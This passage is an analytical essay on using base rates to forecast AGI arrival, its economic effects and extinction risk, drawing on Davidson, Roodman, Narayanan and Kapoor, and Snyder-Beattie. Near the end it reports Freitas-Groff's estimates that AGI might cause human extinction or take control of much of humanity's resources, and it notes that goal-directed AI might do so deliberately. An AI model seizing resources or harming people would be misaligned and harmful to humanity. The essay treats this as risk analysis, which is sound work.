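He also tries two comparisons with biology. A human brain may perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 10²⁴ in the first thirty years of life, while all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history may have performed 10⁴¹. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the time a training run uses as much computing as a lifetime, then the chance of AGI by 2036, averaged over the low and high spending forecasts, is 12%. If AGI reaches a 50% chance only when a training run uses as much computing as evolution did, the chance by 2036 is 17%.

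The harder target gives the higher forecast because it starts counting failures later. GPT-3, the largest system in 2020, used about 3 × 10²³ operations, so on the lifetime assumption AGI had already had nearly an even chance of appearing, and its absence counts heavily against an early date. The evolution version starts counting only at 10²¹ operations, assuming that nobody could develop AGI with less, so it included few failures by 2020. Davidson's central estimate for computing trials is about 15%, and a good part of the increase over 4% comes from leaving out most of the past failures.

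### Weighing the rules against each other

Davidson combines the rules by giving each a weight and then adjusting the weights for how well each predicted that there would be no AGI by 2020. Suppose a forecaster is undecided between f = 1/100 and f = 1/1000. The first rule gave a 61% chance of 64 years without AGI and the second gave 94%. Equal weights therefore become 39% and 61%, and the forecast for 2036 is

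0.39 × 8.9% + 0.61 × 1.5% ≈ 4.4%,

compared with 5.2% if the weights had stayed equal. Rules that expected AGI early lose influence, which mostly restrains the highest forecasts.

The same method can handle the possibility that AGI is impossible, which neither Laplace's prior nor Jeffreys's allows for. If someone gives impossibility a 20% chance in 1956 and otherwise uses *f* = 1/300, that chance rises to 23% by 2020, and the forecast is 3.2% instead of 4.2%. With *f* = 1/10, the chance of impossibility would rise to 67%. Davidson thinks 64 years of failure can't justify so large a change, which he takes as a reason to avoid high values of *f*.

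His central case puts 30% weight each on calendar years, research and computing, and 10% on impossibility, which gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His low case uses f = 1/1000 and leaves out computing, which gives 1% by 2036. His high case uses f = 1/100 with mostly late start dates, which gives 18% by that date. He set the weights by intuition, so the range from 1% to 18% is the spread that different reasonable inputs produce, not a statistical confidence interval.

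The inputs are also easy to confuse with the forecast. Epoch AI gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%, but that is the forecast produced by a first-trial probability of 1/300. A first-trial probability of 4% would have produced a forecast of about 15%.

### Is there such a thing as a trial?

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's guide, objected that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one whose probability is relevant to all later trials. They called the resulting prior "useless".

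Davidson has a good answer to part of this. He sets *f* by estimating how likely success is over a period such as 50 or 100 years. Switching from years to months then gives twelve times as many trials, each with about a twelfth of the chance of success, so the forecast stays the same. For researchers and computing power, he calculates in steps of 0.01%, so the forecast doesn't depend on where one trial ends and the next begins.

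A constant chance of success is harder to defend. Years of research aren't exchangeable, and AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1970. Davidson's longest discussion of this is in his reply to a review by Jeremy Strasser and Alan Hájek, the philosopher who argued that every useful account of probability has a reference class problem. Davidson says the trials are only a convenient way to generate a spread of possible dates, and that another reasonable spread based on the same beliefs would change the forecast by less than a factor of two.

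To test this, he models AGI as several goals that researchers must all achieve, keeping the chance of AGI in the first hundred years at 25%. The forecast for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two goals and to 6.9% with a hundred, because requiring several goals makes success less likely in the early decades and more likely later.

But this model assumes that we have no idea how many goals remain. Suppose we knew that three independent problems were still unsolved after 64 years, and that Laplace's rule gave each a 20% chance of being solved by 2036. The chance of solving all three by then would be 0.2³, or 0.8%, compared with 20% if only one remained. The factor of two therefore holds only if we ignore what AI can already do.

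The economist Robin Hanson begins his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with papers that scatter them throughout. This is a useful warning for readers because, although the formula for these priors fits on one line, the forecast depends on a discount for uncounted failures, an exchange rate taken from image recognition and a set of intuitive weights.

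### Would the same prior predict mind reading?

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* raises another objection to the choice of reference classes, pointing out that the same prior should work for other technologies in these classes, such as mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality or accurate forecasts more than ten years ahead.

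This is less damaging than it may sound. If ten such technologies each had a 4% chance of arriving by 2036, we should expect only 0.4 of them to arrive by then, on average. Davidson also argues that the inputs should differ from case to case. People looked for the philosopher's stone for centuries, no serious researchers are looking for it now, and there is good reason to think it impossible. AGI has a large and growing research field, and the human brain shows that general intelligence can exist.

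These replies keep the method from giving absurd results, but they require more judgment. Someone has to decide that mind reading deserves a lower *f* than AGI, and how much lower. Davidson concedes that his judgments are too coarse to reflect a small change in the definition of AGI, which is awkward because published forecasts define it in quite different ways.

### Forecasts made in 2026

In Davidson's central case, the median date for AGI is after 2100. Forecasters who can see how AI systems perform expect AGI much sooner.

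In July 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus had two relevant questions, each with roughly 1,800 forecasters or more. One is about "weakly general" AI, which has to pass a handful of tests, including a video game. The other, about the first general AI system, has harder tests and also requires a robot that can assemble a model car.

The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, used a different demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its expert panel gave a median 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute also asked the panel and a group of superforecasters, who have top records in past forecasting tournaments, when this agreement would come if it comes before 2100.

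| Forecast | What counts | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2021 | Virtually any cognitive task, at no more than human cost | After 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |

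The two Metaculus dates are four years apart on the same website, so definitions clearly matter. But definitions probably don't explain the whole gap between 2032 and 2050, since different people answered. The last two rows also give dates on the condition that human-level AI arrives this century. If the chance of that is 80%, and half of it falls by 2050, the chance of arrival by 2050 is roughly 40%, so the experts' unconditional median must be later.

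*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) of the research group AI Futures, relies on a measured trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. They estimate that it doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Getting from 16-hour tasks to 2,000-hour tasks, about a year of full-time work, takes seven doublings, or roughly two and a half years at that pace. If the doubling time were seven months, it would take four years.

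A calculation like this estimates when AI will complete tasks of a given length, but a forecaster still has to say what length amounts to AGI. An AI that completes year-long software projects half the time might still fail at much other cognitive work. METR, which makes the measurements, warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks.

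### How much a blind prior should count

Davidson did not intend his 8% as a final forecast. He says his method isn't useful where people can measure both how much progress they have made and how fast they are making it, as with the number of transistors on a chip. AGI only partly fits that description, because we can now measure the rate of progress on some tasks but don't agree on how much more is needed.

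A weakness of the blind prior is that it falls when AGI fails to arrive, even if progress is fast. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. AGI as he defines it had not arrived by then, so the forecast fell, although AI systems had improved enormously in those years. The person in isolation would be right to become more doubtful, but someone who has used the systems has no reason to do the same.

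Updating the inputs only partly fixes this. Davidson's central case assumed the largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2036, but in 2025 Forethought already expected runs to cost more than that soon. Faster spending means more trials, but the trials already completed count as failures, so the forecast rises only if spending keeps growing.

The prior is still useful because it shows how strong the other evidence must be to support a given forecast. Someone who starts at 4.6% and ends at 50% must think the evidence is about 21 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't. To end at 90%, they need a factor of almost 190. A factor of 21 doesn't seem excessive for the progress since 2020, but 190 is hard to justify with tests that mostly cover short, well-defined tasks. The prior also matters even when the evidence is moderately strong. With a factor of 20, a forecaster who starts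 at 1% ends at 17%, and one who starts at 18% ends at 81%.

Davidson's computing trials already raise the forecast because training runs keep growing, and those larger runs are one reason AI systems do better on tests. Someone who starts from the computing version and then adds the test results as if they were independent will count the growth in training runs twice and end up too confident. It is cleaner to start from the calendar-year version, which gives 2.6% for 2036 after 70 failed years, and then update on the measured progress.

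## How fast do major inventions change the economy?

How quickly AGI would change the economy is a separate question from when it will arrive. The history of economic growth offers base rates for the speed of change, but they conflict. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, and electricity, cars and computers never moved it far from that trend for long, so on that record AI probably won't either. But world output grew by less than 0.03% a year before about 5000 BCE and now grows by about 3%, so a forecaster who looks back ten thousand years should not be surprised if growth speeds up again.

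### Where to start the record

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asks whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year, about ten times the present rate, before 2100. He calls this explosive growth. In the estimates he uses, annual growth first passed 0.03% in about 5000 BCE, 0.3% in about 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took 6,400 years and the second about 500. Davidson remarks that a naive extrapolation puts 30% growth a few decades away. Taken literally, the extrapolation has already failed, because if each tenfold increase takes a thirteenth as long as the one before, the next should have taken 40 years and growth should have reached 30% a year before 1950.

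The American series measures output per person in a leading economy, while the long series measures total world output, which also rises when population grows or poor countries catch up. The early world figures are also rough. The estimate for 10,000 BCE is four million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year.

Davidson gives weight to both records, more to the recent one for the next few years and more to the long one for later decades. Economists mostly expect growth to follow the recent record. In the most comprehensive survey he found, the experts' average forecast for growth per person up to 2100 was 2.1% a year, and all of them thought it 90% likely that growth would average less than 5%. But the survey showed them growth rates only for 1900 to 2000, so their answers partly reflect that choice of starting date.

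A forecaster could instead count jumps in growth. Davidson notes that most papers on the very long run describe a structural change around the industrial revolution, not a smooth acceleration. Adding the spread of farming makes two jumps in 12,000 years. With centuries as trials, the rule of succession gives a 3/122 chance, or 2.5%, of another jump in the next hundred years. With doublings of world output as trials, the answer is very different. Output has doubled about 15 times since 10,000 BCE and now doubles about four times a century, so the chance of a century without a jump is

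14/17 × 15/18 × 16/19 × 17/20 ≈ 49%.

Doublings seem to be the better unit, for the same reason that Davidson puts less weight on ancient years in his AGI forecast. But two jumps are weak evidence for a 51% chance of another.

### How an equation reaches infinity

The mathematics of accelerating growth is simple enough to work by hand. Set today's output at 1. At a constant 2% a year, output after 50 years is 1.02⁵⁰, or about 2.7. Now suppose that the growth rate rises in proportion to output, so that an economy twice as large grows by 4% a year and one five times as large by 10%. Output *Y* then changes at the rate

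dY/dt = 0.02Y × Y = 0.02Y².

It follows that 1/Y falls by 0.02 every year, starting from 1. After *t* years,

1/Y = 1 − 0.02t, so Y = 1 / (1 − 0.02t).

At 50 years the denominator is zero, and the equation has no finite value.

| Years from now | Output at a constant 2% | Output if growth rises with output | Growth rate in the accelerating case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 2.5% |
| 25 | 1.64 | 2 | 4% |
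| 40 | 2.21 | 5 | 10% |
| 45 | 2.44 | 10 | 20% |
| 49 | 2.64 | 50 | 100% |
| 50 | 2.69 | No finite value | No finite value |

No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so the equation must stop describing the economy some time before year 50, because something it leaves out has begun to matter. That might happen when output is twice today's level or a thousand times as high, and we can't tell which from the equation. The first row matters more for anyone forecasting now. After ten years the two economies differ by about 2.5%, roughly the effect of one recession, so they would be hard to tell apart using a decade of data.

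David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fits a more careful version to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The data determine how steeply growth rises with output, and the model includes random shocks, so that a plague or the fall of an empire can set the economy back. Starting from 2019, the model's median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Davidson reports that the same model's median date for the first year of 30% growth is 2043.

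The model follows twelve thousand years of history remarkably well, but its errors have a pattern. For each date, Roodman fitted the model to the earlier data and compared its predictions with actual output. Output was above the 90th percentile of the predictions for 1820, 1870 and 1913, but it has been low compared with the predictions in every check since 1990. His smooth curve towards 2047 also shows the recent gap. On that curve, output rises about 61-fold between ten years and one year before 2047, so the growth rate is about 1.8 divided by the number of years left. For 2026 that is 1.8/21, or 8.5%, nearly three times the usual rate.

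An older forecast of this kind has fared worse. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population since the birth of Jesus. They dated infinite population to Friday, 13 November 2026, evidently as a joke. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote.

Roodman doesn't take 2047 literally either. New ideas take time to spread, and any such delay keeps output finite, though it could still become enormous. When his model includes natural resources that growth uses up, output collapses instead of exploding. He concludes only that the human economy tends to be unstable.

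### Why electric motors took decades

Inventions such as steam power, electricity and computers form a more specific reference class. Economists call them general-purpose technologies because they have many uses, can be improved a lot and need other inventions to be fully useful. Most of them took a long time to raise productivity. IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains from steam came only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his engine. Until then, the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy to make much difference.

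The best-known case is electricity. According to Paul David (1990), electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took about two more decades to reach half. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains that factories were slow to switch because their old steam-powered plants still worked and it didn't pay to scrap them. These plants used heavy shafts and belts to carry power to the machines. Early adopters of electricity often kept much of this equipment and used a motor to turn each section of shafting, which saved little. Electricity also remained fairly expensive until regional utilities cut their rates after about 1914.

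In the 1920s, companies built new factories with a separate motor for each machine. They no longer needed the shafts, so the buildings could be lighter and have a single story. Managers could place machines in the order of the work and alter one department without stopping the rest. Manufacturing output per unit of labor and capital had grown by less than 1% a year for three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

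Paul David and Gavin Wright think the surge came from the new factories and the new labor market together. War and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial wages had risen 50 to 70% relative to prices in a decade. The case is good evidence that reorganization takes decades. But because electricity wasn't the only cause of the surge, the case doesn't reliably show how much a technology adds once the reorganization is over.

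It is also unclear which year to count from. Computers took about fifty years to raise American productivity growth if we count from the first electronic machines of the 1940s, but less than twenty if we count from the first mass-market personal computers in 1977. For AI, we could count from 1956 or from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, so a forty-year lag would end in either 1996 or 2062.

### AI as a normal technology

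In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor restate the argument of their influential essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which puts AI in the same class as electricity. They expect AI to have profound effects, but over decades. They divide the path from invention to impact into four stages: researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and finally organizations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model directly speeds up only the first.

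Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the harm in the delay. They also observe that in competitive fields such as law, working faster may just produce more work. If both sides in a lawsuit can draft twice as many motions, neither gains much, and the judge has more to read.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even from rapidly improving AI, so they hold that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis. This is consistent, but it means test scores can't be evidence against it.

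The Substack writer oliviahelens objects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is not continuous with earlier technologies. This is logically right, since accelerating growth also looks ordinary for its first decade. It is a reason not to be reassured by a slow start, but an argument for expecting faster change has to rest on a difference between AI and electricity.

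### If AI replaces the workers

Electric factories still needed workers, and adding motors didn't increase the number of workers. Davidson uses this limit to explain why growth sped up for most of history and then steadied. More output used to feed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. After about 1880, families in richer countries had fewer children even as incomes rose, which broke this feedback loop, and growth settled at a steady rate. AI that could do the work of employees and researchers would restore the loop, because a richer economy could build more AI systems. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, likewise argue that AI could "rekindle" the process behind past acceleration.

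The process depends on increasing returns, meaning that doubling every input more than doubles output. Twice as many factories with twice as many workers make twice as much. They can all use the same ideas, so if technology also becomes twice as good, output quadruples. Roodman gives an example that starts with one unit of everything. Over a generation, investment raises every input from 1 to 2, and output rises from 1 to 4. Four times as much output pays for four times as much investment, so in the next generation each input rises from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. If investment can't increase the number of workers, this feedback is much weaker.

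On this argument, the right precedent for AI is population growth before 1880, not the electric motor. The choice between them depends on how completely AI can replace people. Suppose a product takes ten hours of work, and AI does nine of them instantly and for free. The same workforce can then make ten times as much, but further improvements in AI won't raise output while the tenth hour still needs a person. Output grows by 33% a year if the change takes eight years, and by 4.7% a year if it takes fifty.

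Partial automation could therefore cause a burst of explosive growth that later ends. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare inventions with this temporary effect to the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only while people were still adopting it. They also draw comparisons with the dynamo, which led to many further inventions, and the microscope, which improved research itself. For growth to keep accelerating, AI would have to take over the last hour as well, and the economy would need enough energy and materials. Erdil and Besiroglu treat scarce inputs and the pace of automation as open questions.

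Davidson considers explosive growth this century plausible but far from certain. Without AI that could cause it, he doesn't expect the 2% trend to hold either. In the models he thinks best explain recent growth, steady growth requires ever more researchers because ideas are getting harder to find. These models predict that growth in output per person will slow as population growth slows.

### Many users, few changed firms

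Individuals have taken up AI very quickly. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these were curious early adopters, and that the next 100 million apparently took another year. Their reply is much less convincing now, since OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025. Their evidence about how people use AI is stronger. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users ran one on any given day.

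Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give older survey figures in which 40% of American adults use generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Even if AI doubled what people produced in those hours, total output would rise by at most 3.5%, and only once.

Businesses have moved more slowly. The share of American firms that use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%.

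*AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, published by MIT Sloan in September 2026, describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. This fits the example of the tenth hour, because someone still has to decide what to build, check it and find users.

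The wider economy has changed less. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that effects in labor-force surveys and official records are modest compared with those in experiments. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), Mark Esposito and Liu Zhang, who both work for the AI company micro1, find no difference in job growth between American industries more and less exposed to AI up to early 2026. They concede that their model of gradual adoption predicts this result, but that it is also what we would see if AI had no effect. In the model, a sudden gain in efficiency cuts paid hours by 4.6% at once, while the same gain spread over seven years cuts them by only a quarter of a percent.

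Revenue is the strongest evidence of speed. OpenAI's annualized revenue grew from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News, and The Business Times put it above $40 billion in August 2026. That is still less than 0.04% of a world economy of over $100 trillion. If revenue tripled every year, it would reach about 1% in three years and nearly 10% in five. Companies rarely grow that fast for that long, but this example shows how an industry can grow extremely fast while national statistics barely move, as happened with steam before 1830.

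Individuals can therefore adopt a technology quickly while firms change slowly. An employee can open a chatbot in a minute, much as a factory owner in the 1890s could put in electric lights without moving any machines. But a hospital that wants AI to make diagnoses has to settle who checks them and who is liable for mistakes. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access to new models has probably made adoption slightly faster than for earlier technologies, but only by removing one of several delays.

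### What would separate the two views

Rising revenue and heavy investment fit both views, and so does a slow start. New companies may provide earlier evidence because they have no old factories or equipment to replace. Esposito and Zhang calculate that American firms that began hiring in 1978 or later had 42% of all payroll jobs by 1998. If AI can replace most workers, new companies should soon take large markets from established ones while employing very few people. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, new companies will face the same regulators and cautious customers as established ones. Esposito and Zhang cite studies in which business formation rose by 10 to 20% in the industries where AI is best suited to the work of starting a company. But those studies count applications and registrations, and many new businesses never sell much.

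The software figures offer another test. If the amount of code has grown more than the amount of useful software because of old habits, the gap should narrow over several years as companies reorganize. If AI learns to do the remaining steps itself, the gap could close much sooner, without that reorganization.

AI research may matter most. According to *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to depend on feedback from real-world use, whereas in the scenario *AI 2027* superintelligence emerges inside a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI was nowhere close to improving itself recursively, but acknowledged that they are more likely to be wrong if it does. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February, though it used its own models to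 make the ratings. Faster research would support the explosive view only if it also sped up change outside the laboratory.

Sustained world growth well above 5% a year would be the clearest evidence for explosive growth, but it might come late. In the simple equation, growth starts at 2%, takes 30 years to pass 5%, and then reaches 10% only ten years later.

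## How likely is human extinction from a new technology?

Forecasters cannot estimate the probability of human extinction by counting past cases, because nobody would be left to count one. *Homo sapiens* has survived for some 200,000 years, which is long enough to put an upper limit on the risk from natural causes. That record is much less help with a technology that has existed for eighty years, and no help with one that nobody has built. Forecasters have therefore tried other reference classes, including animals that humans wiped out, earlier inventions that looked dangerous, and recalled cars.

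### Two hundred thousand years of survival

One way to estimate the natural risk is to list asteroids, volcanoes and every other hazard and add up the chances, but the list might omit a hazard that nobody has discovered. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, avoid this problem by working from humanity's age, since our ancestors faced all the natural hazards at once. If the chance of extinction is a constant μ per year, the chance of lasting *t* years is e^(−μt). They look for the μ that would have made our survival unlikely, and first set that chance at 10%:

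e^(−200,000μ) = 0.1, so μ = ln 10 / 200,000 ≈ 2.3 / 200,000, or about 1 in 87,000.

If the natural risk were any higher, our species would have had less than a 10% chance of lasting this long. Replacing the 10% with one in a million, for near certainty, raises the upper bound to about 1 in 14,000. A longer record of survival lowers the bound.

| Record | Ceiling if survival had a 10% chance | Ceiling if survival had a one-in-a-million chance |
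|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year |
| *Homo sapiens*, using older fossils, 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Like the rule of three for nuclear weapons, this method gives upper limits rather than best guesses. The rule of succession gives a best guess of 1 in 200,002 for the next year, or about 0.05% for the next century.

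The ceilings fit what we know about other species. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million years of a species' existence, or 1 in 560,000 a year, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Volcanic eruptions that eject more than a thousand cubic kilometers of material do seem to happen more often than the ceilings allow for extinction, about once every 17,000 years by a recent estimate. But they probably don't threaten extinction, because the most severe of the past two million years came 74,000 years ago, and people in South Africa thrived before and after it.

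Snyder-Beattie and colleagues warn that their ceilings cover only risks that have stayed constant or fallen since early humans. Our ancestors never faced nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or AGI. By the rule of three, 81 years with nuclear weapons can't rule out even a risk of 3% a year. For AGI, *t* is zero, so the formula gives e^0 = 1 whatever the value of μ, and the record can't rule out any level of risk.

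They suspect that the risks people create are much larger than the natural ones. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at one in three or higher. Even if just one nuclear war in a thousand would lead to extinction, his estimate implies an extinction risk of at least 1 in 3,000 in 1962, more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the annual natural risk. Some risks are partly natural and partly human-made, such as a natural disease that spreads by air travel. Anyone who thinks such a disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year must believe that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times as dangerous as it was to our ancestors.

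### The anthropic shadow

Any species that studies its own past will find that it survived, whether it was safe or lucky. *Anthropic shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this survivor bias leads anyone who takes the historical record at face value to underestimate the risk of events that could have ended humanity. The title refers to the histories that nobody could be around to observe.

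Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked how much this bias might affect their ceilings. They suppose that early humans had to reach a further step, such as language, before anyone could study the past. If that step happens by chance at a constant rate, allowing for the bias less than doubles the ceilings, however slow the rate. When extinction is very likely, the few species that reach the step before dying out must have reached it quickly, so they look back on a short record, whereas ours is long.

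The bias becomes severe only if the step takes a nearly fixed time, close to 200,000 years. Every surviving species would then have a record of that length, so it could learn nothing about its extinction risk from the record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because people in parts of Africa made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behavior became widespread in Europe.

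Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there is no distortion to correct. Our beliefs should depend on the evidence we have, and it doesn't matter in itself that we could not easily have had different evidence. Suppose there are 1,000 safe planets, of which one in ten suffers a catastrophe, and 1,000 dangerous planets, of which half do. A catastrophe ends all life nine times out of ten.

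| | Safe planets | Dangerous planets |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 900 | 500 |
| Catastrophe, but life survives | 10 | 50 |
| Catastrophe ends all life | 90 | 450 |

The people on one planet find no catastrophe in their past and want to know whether their planet is safe or dangerous. Of the 1,400 planets that have life and a clean record, 900 are safe, so there is a 64% chance that theirs is. They would get the same answer if they ignored the anthropic shadow and compared the 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe on a safe planet with the 50% chance on a dangerous one. The worry about the shadow is that a clean record seems to be almost no evidence of safety, since among planets that still have life, 99% of the safe ones (900 of 910) and 91% of the dangerous ones (500 of 550) have one. But being alive is also evidence of safety, because life has survived on 910 safe planets and only 550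 dangerous ones. Combining both pieces of evidence gives 64%.

Thomas seems to be right that being alive counts as evidence, even though nobody could have observed the alternative. A patient who wakes up after an operation couldn't have observed the alternative either, but waking up is still some evidence that the surgeon was competent. The long record is hard to apply to new technologies because they are new, and survivor bias has little to do with it.

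### Catastrophes that most people survived

Human extinction has no past cases, so a forecaster who wants a base rate drawn from actual events can count mass deaths instead. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt combines Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labor and natural disasters. He finds 17 events, all of them wars, famines or epidemics, that each killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade. Eleven have happened since 1500, which gives a base rate of about 2% a year.

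Above the 1% threshold, catastrophes that kill ten times as large a share of humanity are about a tenth as frequent. Steinhardt therefore estimates a 0.2% chance per year of a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, or about 5% over the next 25 years.

These rates depend on how well people recorded disasters. Catastrophes appear to become more common in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even famines, which better farming should have made rarer. Steinhardt thinks reporting bias is very likely. The decades since about 1960 have been unusually calm. When he lowers the threshold to deaths of 0.1% of humanity, he counts nine famines and five major wars in the first half of the twentieth century but only one of each in the second half. He thinks better food production may have reduced famine for good, but he is less confident that the decline in major wars will last.

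The pattern probably breaks down before it reaches extinction, because the last people are much harder to kill than the first. A disease spreads less easily once the survivors are few and scattered, and a disaster that killed 99% of the people alive today would leave about 80 million. If catastrophes that kill 1% of humanity have a 1 in 50 chance each year and those that kill 10% have a 1 in 500 chance, extending the pattern would give extinction a 1 in 5,000 chance. At that rate, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would have been e^−40, or practically zero. Humanity might also have lasted this long because the Stone Age was much less dangerous than the modern world, but that seems less likely.

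### Six reference classes for AGI

Zach Freitas-Groff looked for reference classes that would include the arrival of AGI more capable than people. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), he estimates the chance that such AI causes human extinction and the share of humanity's resources it would come to control. The table gives his results for the first fifty years. He calls them rough and recommends them only as a starting point.

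| Reference class | Extinction, lowest to highest | Extinction, average | Extinction, geometric mean | Share of resources, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New intelligent species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | 0.52% | 6.0% |
| Known extinction threats | 0 to 0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.00037% | No estimate |
| Past inventions | 0.61% to 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% | 13.7% |
| Organizations | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate | 20% |
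| Current AI systems | 0 to 0.10% | 0.072% | 0.14% | 30.5% |
| Product defects | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.065% | No estimate |
| All classes, weighted | | 3.75% | 0.032% | 15.7% |

(For current AI systems the geometric mean is higher than the average, which is normally impossible. It happens here because he replaces estimates of zero before calculating it.)

Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the arrival of new intelligent species, because people who worry about AGI often compare it to the arrival of humans among other animals. About half of all species of megafauna, or very large animals, died out after humans reached them. But humans are only one of eight living species of great ape, and he knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven. Dividing by eight cuts the estimate from 50% to about 6%, and dividing by the 450 or so species of primate cuts it to 0.1%. To support counting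 the other species, he cites Joe Carlsmith's argument that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. But AGI would presumably resemble the most intelligent ape more than the average one, so the undivided 50% may be the better comparison.

Freitas-Groff also has to convert the timescale of past extinctions into one for AI. Humans took thousands of years to wipe out the mammoths, so using calendar time gives almost no extinctions in the first fifty years. But AI might think much faster, and he calculates that in fifty years it could perform as many computations as all human brains have in history. His average combines the two assumptions.

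Humans may not resemble the animals that died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention that a large population, a wide range and a varied diet all protect a species, and humans have all three. Large animals tend to have small populations and breed slowly. Other human species might be a closer comparison, but there are few cases. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think our own ancestors probably drove some of them to extinction, though climate may have played a part.

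Known extinction threats give the lowest estimates. The class includes asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war and biological attacks, and its highest figure, for bioterrorism, is about 1 in 90,000 a year. Freitas-Groff thinks the class probably understates the risk from AGI, because it is very hard to kill everyone by accident and AI with goals might do it on purpose. The figures are also uncertain. He uses a published estimate of 1 in 2 million a year for nuclear war that leads to extinction or permanent collapse. But if nuclear war has a 1% chance each year, as several estimates suggest, and one such war in a thousand ends in extinction, the risk is 1 in 100,000 a year, twenty times as high.

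He considers the remaining classes much less informative:

- **Organizations.** Governments and companies combine many minds, so in a sense they are already more intelligent than any individual. They control a great deal, and in the United States government spending is about 44% of GDP. But people run them and share in what they own.
- **Current AI systems.** A few dozen incidents at most had involved deaths. Freitas-Groff tried several statistical curves to extrapolate from these to eight billion deaths, and none of them fitted the data.
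- **Product defects.** Manufacturers recall 58.5% of car models within fifty years, but American companies recalled only 0.02% of meat by weight. It is hard to decide which of these defects, if any, is comparable to a fatal flaw in AGI.

### Zero extinctions in nine inventions

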